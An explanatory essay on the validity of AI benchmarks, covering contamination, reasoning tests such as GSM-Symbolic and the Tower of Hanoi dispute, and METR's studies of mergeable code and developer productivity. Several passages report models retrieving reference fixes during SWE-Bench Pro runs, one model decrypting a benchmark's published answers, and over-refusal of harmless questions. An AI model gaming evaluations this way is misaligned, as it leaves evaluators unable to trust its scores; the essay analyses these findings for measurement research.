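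### Freshly written twins

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new arithmetic word problems that match those in GSM8K in number of steps and size of answer. Annotators shown five problems, only one of them new, picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was no harder.

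Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did consistently worse. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, so even a model with a large drop could have real skill.

Memorization explains only part of the drops. If models had memorized GSM8K, those most likely to generate its text should have had the largest drops. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.36 between that likelihood and the size of the drop, but they also report the same figure as a squared correlation, which is inconsistent. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no drop. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, though it was not especially likely to generate the text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training method passed on the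 reasoning behind the answers without the problems themselves.

Developers now test their own models on altered versions of benchmark questions. *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 83.2% on the original questions in CharXiv, a test of reasoning about charts, and 85.1% on a remixed set. All the models tested did slightly better on the remix. This is evidence against a large effect from memorization, but the remix may be a little easier, which could hide a small effect. The system card omits another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because many of its images were in the training data and equally difficult variants were hard to make.

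A twin can also miss contamination. Olmo 3 improved as much on unseen MuSR items as on seen ones, so a twin in the same style might have shown no drop.

### Answers found during the test

Systems that can search the web may also find answers online that were never in their training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this problem on six sets of medical questions. They distinguish three grades of leakage: a search may return traces of the benchmark, such as its name; a page containing the question or its source; or a page containing the question and its answer.

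On MedMCQA, an older benchmark, Wang and colleagues' main test system could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It was right on 97.5% of a group of questions whose answers it had found, 84% where it had found only traces of the benchmark, and 62% where it had found the question without the answer. The last group may have contained harder questions, but finding the question alone did not guarantee success. They estimate that leakage raised scores by up to 4%. Web search raised the system's MedMCQA score from 72.5% to 87.3%, so most of that gain probably came from legitimate reading.

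Coding benchmarks built from old pull requests are more exposed because the project has usually published the fix. The fix may be on the web, in the project's version history inside the test environment, or both. Datacurve, the maker of DeepSWE, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 read the fix from the environment in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026).

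The company Cursor found a much higher rate for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that a model audited 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, without information on which had passed. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor then removed the project history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

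Cursor has an interest in the result because it sells a coding assistant and trains models that compete with Claude. But the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, and Jain says Cursor does not consider the higher figure reliable.

### How many copied answers were needed

Opus 4.8 did not necessarily need the fix to solve the 63% of its solved tasks for which it retrieved one. In the open environment, it solved about 637 of the 731 tasks and retrieved the fix for about 401 of those. In the sealed environment, it solved about 534, a net loss of 103. If all of the lost tasks were among the 401, the model still solved 298 of them, or 74%, without retrieval.

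That estimate assumes that sealing the environment affected no other tasks. Counting the tasks outside the 401 gives a bound that does not need this assumption. Even if the model solved all 330 of them in the sealed environment, its remaining 204 successes there must have come from the 401. It therefore solved at least half of the retrieved tasks without retrieval, if the audit's labels are right.

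Dan and colleagues observed the same thing more directly while repairing SWE-Bench Pro. A leading model had copied the reference fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%). The other 114 tasks make up 15.6% of the benchmark, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's study.

Dan and colleagues also summarize a separate repair, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026). With leakage blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 failures became passes. If chance differences between runs alone had caused the changes, the two numbers should have been much closer. The project blocked websites and hid test files at the same time, so the 186 new failures do not measure the effect of web access alone.

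Leakage helps some systems much more than others, so it can change their ranking. In Cursor's runs, sealing the environment lowered the older Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than a point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% in the open environment and trailed it by 71.6% to 76.1% in the sealed one. Jain reports that models tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. In Dan and colleagues' own test with the network open, only 32 of Claude Opus 5's 642 runs contacted a site that hosts code.

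Success in a sealed environment doesn't prove original work, because the model may be reproducing a fix from its training data. Claude Opus 5 achieved its near-perfect score on SWE-Bench Pro V2 without web access, so it could not have copied the fixes from the web during the test. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that it could still have reproduced them from training data, since the fixes are older than the models.

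### When looking up a fix is part of the job

If a company running an old version of Django discovers that its website accepts usernames with a trailing newline, a good engineer would check whether Django has fixed the fault, then upgrade or copy the change. An assistant that spent an hour inventing its own repair would be worse than one that looked up the fix. But a Django maintainer working on the day Grosse reported the fault would have had the same issue and the same code, and could not have looked up a fix because none existed yet.

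Looking something up is part of the skill if the source would be available in the situation the claim is about. Both the company and the maintainer can use Python's documentation and reports of similar bugs, but only the company can use the published fix. Neither has access to a benchmark's hidden tests, so reading them introduces measurement error in either case.

SWE-bench restores the code to its state before the maintainer fixed it, but in an unrestricted test environment a system can still find the later fix. If systems that can repair new faults and systems that cannot are equally good at finding published fixes, they pass such a task equally often. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a pass is no evidence that a system can repair new faults. It is still decent evidence that the system can find and apply an existing fix.

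A system breaks no instruction by using a published fix if nobody has told it to avoid them, although the term "reward hacking" suggests misconduct. In one of Cursor's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a bug and found that the copy of the program in the test environment no longer had it. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and looked for the fix, as most engineers would. The fault lay in the test environment, which was supposed to represent an unsolved problem.

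Sealing the test environment also cuts the system off from documentation and discussions that a maintainer would read, so the score measures how well the system works without them. An environment with a copy of the web from the day of the report would match the maintainer's situation better, but would take a lot of work to build. Jain accepts that some benchmarks should leave access open, and asks evaluators to decide which behaviour they want to measure and to describe the set-up with the score.

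### Remedies

Fresh tasks are the most direct protection against contamination, because a model cannot have trained on a fix written after its training ended. Later models may not be protected, since their training data may include the tasks. Builders are also limited to the faults people report, and Chen and colleagues note that such benchmarks are small and cover a limited range of problems. Scores from different months may not be comparable if one month's faults are harder.

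Private tasks stay useful longer than public ones. OpenAI recommends having experts write them, as it did for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Testing a commercial model still means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues withheld a few extra GSM1k problems in case the rest leaked that way. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three independent open models reached 95%. Delayed publication keeps the problems secret while the test is in use and lets outsiders audit them later, but it also means retiring the test.

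A marker string, often called a canary string, is an unusual sequence of characters that benchmark builders put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. It works only if developers filter for it and every copy retains it. A reworded question has no marker, and neither does the corrected line in Django's own code, so markers help against direct copies of the benchmark files but do little about other contamination. Encrypting the answers can also fail. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the published answers.

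Sealed environments make it harder for a model to look up answers during the test, but they don't stop it from recalling answers seen in training. Some are also sealed better than others. CAIS removed the project history from its SWE-Bench Pro environments and blocked GitHub, but warned that more powerful models might find other ways to get the answers. Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model itself, which is stricter than blocking a list of sites, and grade each change in a fresh copy of the environment.

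The best available test of whether a system can repair new faults uses fresh tasks in a sealed environment. Fresh tasks reduce the chance that the system saw the answers in training, and the seal keeps it from looking them up during the test. Evaluators who have to use old public tasks can run them both with and without outside access. The difference between the scores estimates how much the system gains from that access. Because the system may still remember answers from training, the sealed score is an upper limit on what it can do without help from the web or memory. That limit may be too low if the system was unlucky in a single run or the seal removed legitimate sources.

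## Whether a correct answer shows reasoning

A fresh question in a sealed test environment keeps a model from copying the answer, and many readers then take a correct answer as a sign that the model reasoned. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Only a system that reasons can answer this question.
2. The model answered it.
3. Therefore, the model reasoned.

An answer marked correct shows that a model reasoned if the answer could be reached only by reasoning and is in fact correct. The second condition can fail if the answer key is wrong. The first is harder to check, because it covers every possible way of reaching the answer, and most benchmarks record only the answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) define logical reasoning as an agent taking logical steps towards a "novel" goal. They require novelty because an agent that repeats steps it has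 already seen may only be remembering them.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that gives sensible replies without reasoning. He was arguing against the idea that anything that can reply sensibly to whatever people type is intelligent. This idea underlies the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

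An hour of typed conversation can take only a finite number of courses. Suppose programmers give a machine a list of every course in which one side always makes sense. When a person types a sentence, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. After the person replies, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would pass the test, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

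Block allows that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. If Martians traded with us and contributed to our journals, we would not call them unintelligent on learning that their minds worked differently. Block rules out only certain processes, such as looking up stored replies, so his thought experiment does not support denying that language models reason merely because they are unlike brains. Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion and argues that the lookup machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, an examiner should in principle be able to detect that lack from the machine's behaviour alone.

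Block's machine would be too large to build. Block roughly estimates that an hour's conversation would need 10<sup>1500</sup> entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, since the dispute is about what intelligence is. This argument doesn't help someone judge a real model, which cannot contain such a list.

But a benchmark is much smaller than a conversation. A lookup table for 500 questions needs only 500 rows, and if the questions are public, anyone can fill it in. The first premise is therefore false for a fixed, public set of questions. It becomes more plausible as the range of possible questions grows, which is a reason to vary them.

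### Changing names and numbers

A model that solves a problem about Sophie's 31 apples by reasoning should also solve it when the name changes to Omar and the number to 27. A model that has only memorized the answer will fail. Mirzadeh and colleagues applied this test to the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K. They turned 100 of them into templates with replaceable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each, for a total of 5,000 questions. They tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples before every question.

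Another set of questions includes a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
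|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as support for the hypothesis that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. The third column is weak evidence for this broad hypothesis, because GPT-4o lost almost nothing and o1-mini did slightly better.

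Statisticians also questioned the smaller drops. In 2025, Ivanova and colleagues argued that the comparison has to allow for chance in the original scores as well as the new ones. With only 100 original questions, a score of 87% has a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question will still answer it correctly after a change of names, so any variation is evidence against understanding. This is a demanding standard, and they admit that people's answers vary a little too.

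Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and controlled for differences in question difficulty. Only eight performed significantly differently on the new questions. Those questions contained larger numbers than the originals, and after the team accounted for this, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight. A model that makes mistakes multiplying large numbers may still have reasoned correctly about the problem. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the team found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

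One hundred questions are too few to reveal a small drop, so a result that is not significant does not prove that there was none. Długosz and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their findings may not apply to larger ones.

The drops in the last column are too large to be chance, but the models may have misinterpreted the questions rather than failed to reason about them. People who write word problems seldom include irrelevant facts, so a reader who expects every number to matter may decide that small kiwis shouldn't be counted. Giving the same questions to schoolchildren would help to settle this.

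### Right once and right every time

Changes like these seldom cause errors in models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout. Each model attempted every question six times without tools.

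In 8% of the wrong answers, a model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, such as by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition the writers had changed. Since about 9% of all attempts were wrong, this happened in fewer than one attempt in 100. The rate for altered riddles alone is probably higher, because many of the questions have no familiar version. The 12 best models scored about the same on originals and variants, but the originals were also new, so this is not evidence about well-known questions.

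The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When they had to be right four times on each of the four questions in a family, or 16 times in all, their average fell to 86%. Kelly and colleagues estimate this stricter score from the six attempts. If *c* of them were correct, the chance that four drawn at random were all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A model that was right five times out of six gets a credit of 5/15, or one third, whereas an ordinary average would give it five sixths. A family's score is the product of its four credits.

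An average over attempts doesn't show how a model's errors are distributed. Of two models that both score 90%, one might always get the same nine questions out of ten right and always get the tenth wrong, while the other has a 90% chance of being right on each attempt at any question. If a question counts only when a model answers it correctly four times in a row, the first model still scores 90%, but the second scores about 66%. The first model is much easier to work with because users can learn which questions not to give it.

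GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the first kind. It was right on 97.8% of attempts. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have completed only about 70% of the families without a mistake. Its strict score was 92.4% because it failed a few questions nearly every time and almost never failed the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on the strict score. Refusals to answer harmless questions account for 4.4 points of that gap.

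A benchmark can rank systems consistently even when a single verdict is a poor guide to what a system will do on its next attempt. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that its overall scores correlate at 0.98 or more between repetitions of the benchmark, but when the same test was run three times, all three verdicts agreed in only 79% of cases.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial group had got it wrong, so the 86% does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. It also does not show that models are less reliable than people. Volunteers working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on their one attempt, below the best models' single-attempt scores, and nobody tested whether people could be right 16 times in a row.

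Most of the errors also came from visual perception rather than reasoning. A model acting as judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to perceptual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, and a second model produced almost the same figure. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning that Gemini 4 Carbon did, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision tasks. Among the nine best models, strict scores ranged from 83% to 97% on text-only families and from 64% to 89% on those with images. The text questions are a better measure of how well these models reason, because a model that cannot see the steam above a mug will miscount the mugs even if its reasoning is good.

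### Low scores on impossible puzzles

People also infer from a wrong answer that a system cannot reason. This assumes that any system able to reason would have answered correctly. A 2025 dispute about puzzles showed how easily that assumption can fail.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be raised step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move, and a program checked the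 list.

The models' accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles reached a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, most of the decline came at around eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving the models the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalizes to more complex problems.

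*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The experiment it was replying to had included such puzzles and counted every one as a failure. A perfect reasoner and a random guesser both score zero on an impossible puzzle, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score provides no evidence about reasoning.

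Lawsen also blamed the limit on output. At about 10 tokens per move, the list for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens, and the list for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds the models' limit of 64,000. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before 12 disks, but attributes this to their stopping before they had to. One model did write that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early cannot explain illegal moves near the start of a list, though, and Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first mistake typically came at around move 40 of 255.

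The revised version of "The Illusion of Thinking" removed the River Crossing puzzles that were impossible to solve and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. It kept the paper's conclusion, partly because most of the models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the river-crossing and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable crossings, the model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, but had much more trouble moving five pairs with a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The researchers then asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, which removes the output limit, and the model still failed at around eight disks. The output limit therefore doesn't fully explain the failures,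 though this result comes from one model and ten trials at each size.

Small slips could explain much of the collapse. If a model understands the method but gets 1% of its moves wrong, its chance of a perfect solution falls quickly:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses nine kinds of puzzle, similarly describes small errors that compound as each extra disk doubles the length of the solution. But a constant error rate does not fit all the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks than with 10.

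Whether slips should count against a model depends on what the test is meant to measure. The low scores are fair if reasoning includes carrying out hundreds of steps by hand without an error, but much too harsh if it means understanding how to solve the puzzle. In the second case, Lawsen's alternative of asking for a short program that solves the puzzle looks better. Lawsen tried this on several models with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked, though the trials were few. But Shojaee and colleagues observe that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data. A model can write the program from memory, so a correct program is no better as proof of reasoning than a correct answer to a familiar question.

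### Final answers and proofs

A model can also reach the right answer by a bad argument. In the earlier question about whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, a model might reason that half of all numbers are odd and that four fifths of those are not multiples of 5, then multiply 1,000 by 0.4 to get 400. This method gives the correct answer only because the range divides into exactly 100 blocks of ten. For the numbers from 1 to 1,003, it gives 401.2, but the true count is 402. If only the final answer is graded, a model that noticed the blocks and one that was lucky get the same score, whereas someone grading a written proof would check whether it included that step.

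In 2025, grading models on proofs instead of final answers made a large difference to their scores. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' written solutions to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs. Every model in the first round averaged less than 5% of the marks, although some of them did well on AIME, where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The gap did not last, and in July systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

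Human graders are slow and can miss a gap in a long argument. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from what came before, so the steps of an accepted proof are no longer in doubt. Kelly and colleagues contrast the models' mistakes on easy questions with the computer-checked work of 2026 on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, two of the most famous problems in mathematics.

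People still have to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Suppose someone wants to state in Lean that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, and writes that beyond any number there are two different primes *p* and *q* with (*p* − *q*)² ≤ 4. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so a subtraction that would go below zero gives zero. If *p* is 7 and *q* is 11, then *p* − *q* is 0 and the condition holds. Any two large primes satisfy the condition if the smaller comes first, so Lean would accept a very short proof that shows nothing about pairs that differ by 2.

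A correct formal statement can also be narrower than its popular description. OpenAI's proof of September 2026 shows that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof, released in November, needs no outside force. Both proofs have computer-checkable versions, but they establish different theorems, so a reader has to read the formal statement to know which one the computer checked.

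Even a perfect proof does not show how a model found it, since Block's machine could store proofs as easily as conversation. New theorems are much better evidence of reasoning than old ones because there was no finished proof to store. The system may have borrowed ideas from earlier work, as mathematicians do, but it had to combine them into a new argument. The first premise is about as secure as it can be for new theorems, at least for anyone who counts a very long search as reasoning.

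### When a reliable answer is enough

Many users will say they don't care whether a model reasons as long as its answers are right. A sailor can rely on a printed tide table, which does no reasoning. Ned Block's hypothetical machine, which only looks up stored replies, would be just as useful in an hour's conversation as a person who gave the same replies.

This is a good reply when users can test a system on the kind of question they will later ask, as the company that samples faults from its own code can. If an accountant draws 300 past queries at random and the system answers them all correctly, its true error rate on such queries is very probably below 1%. The accountant would need to check the answers independently, and to repeat the test if the queries or the system changed.

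That reply is weaker when users cannot draw such a sample. A tide table for Dover is useless in Boston, but someone who understands tides could make a table for Boston from the right measurements. Similarly, a system that has learned a general method is more likely to cope with an unfamiliar problem than one that has stored solutions to familiar ones. Evidence about how a system reaches its answers is therefore useful when new questions may differ from earlier ones.

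## Whether high scores predict useful work

People who cannot try a system on their own work usually rely on its published scores. They are predicting that the systems with high scores will also be the most helpful. Researchers can check this prediction against a criterion such as accepted code or time saved. Berndt and colleagues include such predictive evidence among the things that would support interpreting a pass rate as a measure of broad capability. But nobody can observe usefulness directly, and every substitute measure has faults.

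| Criterion | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers accept the code | Correctness and quality, in the eyes of people who must live with the code | Reviewers disagree, miss faults and change their standards over time |
| The work takes less time | The cost of prompting, waiting and checking, as well as the benefit | People choose which work to do with AI, and quality may change along with speed |
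| Users prefer the answer | What people like, over a wide range of requests | Users reward style and cannot check everything |
| Fewer defects appear later | Faults that tests and reviewers missed | The data take months to arrive, and a defect can have many causes |

Chance errors in a criterion make a good benchmark look worse than it is. If *ρ<sub>s</sub>* and *ρ<sub>c</sub>* are the reliabilities of the scores and the criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation that researchers observe is

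$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_s\,\rho_c}$$

Suppose a benchmark's scores would correlate 0.80 with usefulness if both were measured without chance error. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and the measure of usefulness has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.54. Shared bias inflates the correlation, as when the grader and the human reviewers both favour heavily commented code, and correcting for unreliability does not remove that inflation.

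### Code that maintainers would merge

In a study published in March 2026, METR compared SWE-bench Verified's test results with the judgments of four active project maintainers. Two were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, without being told whether a person or a model had written each change. The main analysis uses their verdicts only for changes that had passed the tests and counts all others as rejected. METR made approval easier by removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers not to object if a change came without tests.

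The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had once merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of these fixes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably about minor details. METR used the 68% as a baseline, dividing the merge rate for a model's changes by it. For example, if the tests pass 60% of a model's changes and the maintainers would merge 34%, the gap is 26 points. Dividing 34 by 68 gives an adjusted merge rate of 50%. The 60% needs no adjustment because all the human-written fixes pass the tests, so the gap shrinks to 10 points.

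Across the five models, the average gap was 34.9 points before this adjustment and 24.2 after it. These two figures are enough to recover the averages behind them. If *t* is the share of changes that passed the tests and *m* the share that the maintainers would merge, both in percent, then

$$t - m = 34.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad t - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2$$

which gives an *m* of about 23 and a *t* of about 58. The tests passed 58% of the models' attempts, and the maintainers would have merged 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

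METR reports a standard error of 2.7 points for the adjusted gap, but this leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. The baseline comes from only 47 human-written fixes, so its true value could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which were already part of their projects. If that made them more generous, the baseline is too high and the adjusted gap too wide. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether the project or the reviewer was stricter.

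Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the fault, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Passing a change that does not fix the fault is a grading error. When maintainers reject a working change for poor quality, that is evidence of underrepresentation, because the benchmark was not designed to measure code quality. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more changes that passed without fixing the fault. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

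Newer models' scores rose 9.6 points a year faster on the tests than in the maintainers' reviews. METR treats this as weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release. For scikit-learn, scores rose faster in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

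METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after a reviewer objects. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The result therefore applies to code that a model submits without feedback, and a team whose engineers send work back with comments could get better code from the same model.

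A gap in level matters less to a buyer than a change in order. METR estimated for each model the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time:

| Model | By the tests | By the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
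| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first either way, but GPT-5 drops from second place to level with the oldest model. METR warns that these estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are similar in length. Five models are also too few to show how well Verified ranks models by mergeable code. Still, a buyer in 2025 who cared about code quality would have had reason to distrust GPT-5's second place.

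### Time saved

Even a perfect prediction of which changes maintainers would accept would leave out the cost of the failures. Say a developer needs time *T* to do a task by hand, spends time *c* on instructing an assistant and checking its work, and gets a usable result with probability *p*. If the developer does the task by hand whenever the assistant fails, the expected time is

$$c + (1-p)\,T$$

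The assistant saves time only if *c*, the time spent instructing it and checking its work, is less than *pT*, where *p* is its chance of success and *T* is the time the developer would need to do the task alone. For a two-hour task with a 50% chance of success, the limit is 60 minutes. If the assistant passes the tests half the time but produces mergeable code only 30% of the time, the limit falls to 36 minutes, so a system with a respectable pass rate can still slow its users down.

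*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first experiment on developers' time. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

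Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts also expected a saving, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. The best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, in which experts worked on large, familiar projects with high standards, so the result did not show that AI was useless to other programmers. The estimate was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimated that if the effect varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics, repeated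 trials could plausibly find anything from 55% less time to 193% more. It put the probability that AI slows developers down on average at 66% to 79%.

That result is now out of date because the tools have changed a great deal. METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and estimated a speedup instead of a slowdown. Ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

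METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. One never completed a task on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

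An experiment can miss a large benefit from AI if developers withhold some tasks from it. For example, a developer might have ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. The full list takes 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the experiment shows no saving. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, although its data are "only very weak evidence" of how much larger.

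### Speed and value

Researchers who use surveys don't have to persuade people to work without AI. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times.

AI can speed up a person's tasks without making their work more valuable. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on analyses that AI does not speed up. With AI, the researcher spends 36 hours on analyses and 4 hours making four dashboards that would each have taken 10 hours by hand. This week's tasks would have taken 76 hours without AI, so the researcher seems to be working 1.9 times as fast. But if each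 dashboard is worth no more than an hour of analysis, the week's work is worth no more than it was before. A benchmark of dashboard tasks would predict the gain in speed but not whether the work became more valuable.

METR doubts that the gains are as large as reported. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest increase in value of any group. Seven respondents answered "at least 10 times" to two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so the respondents may also be unusually keen on AI.

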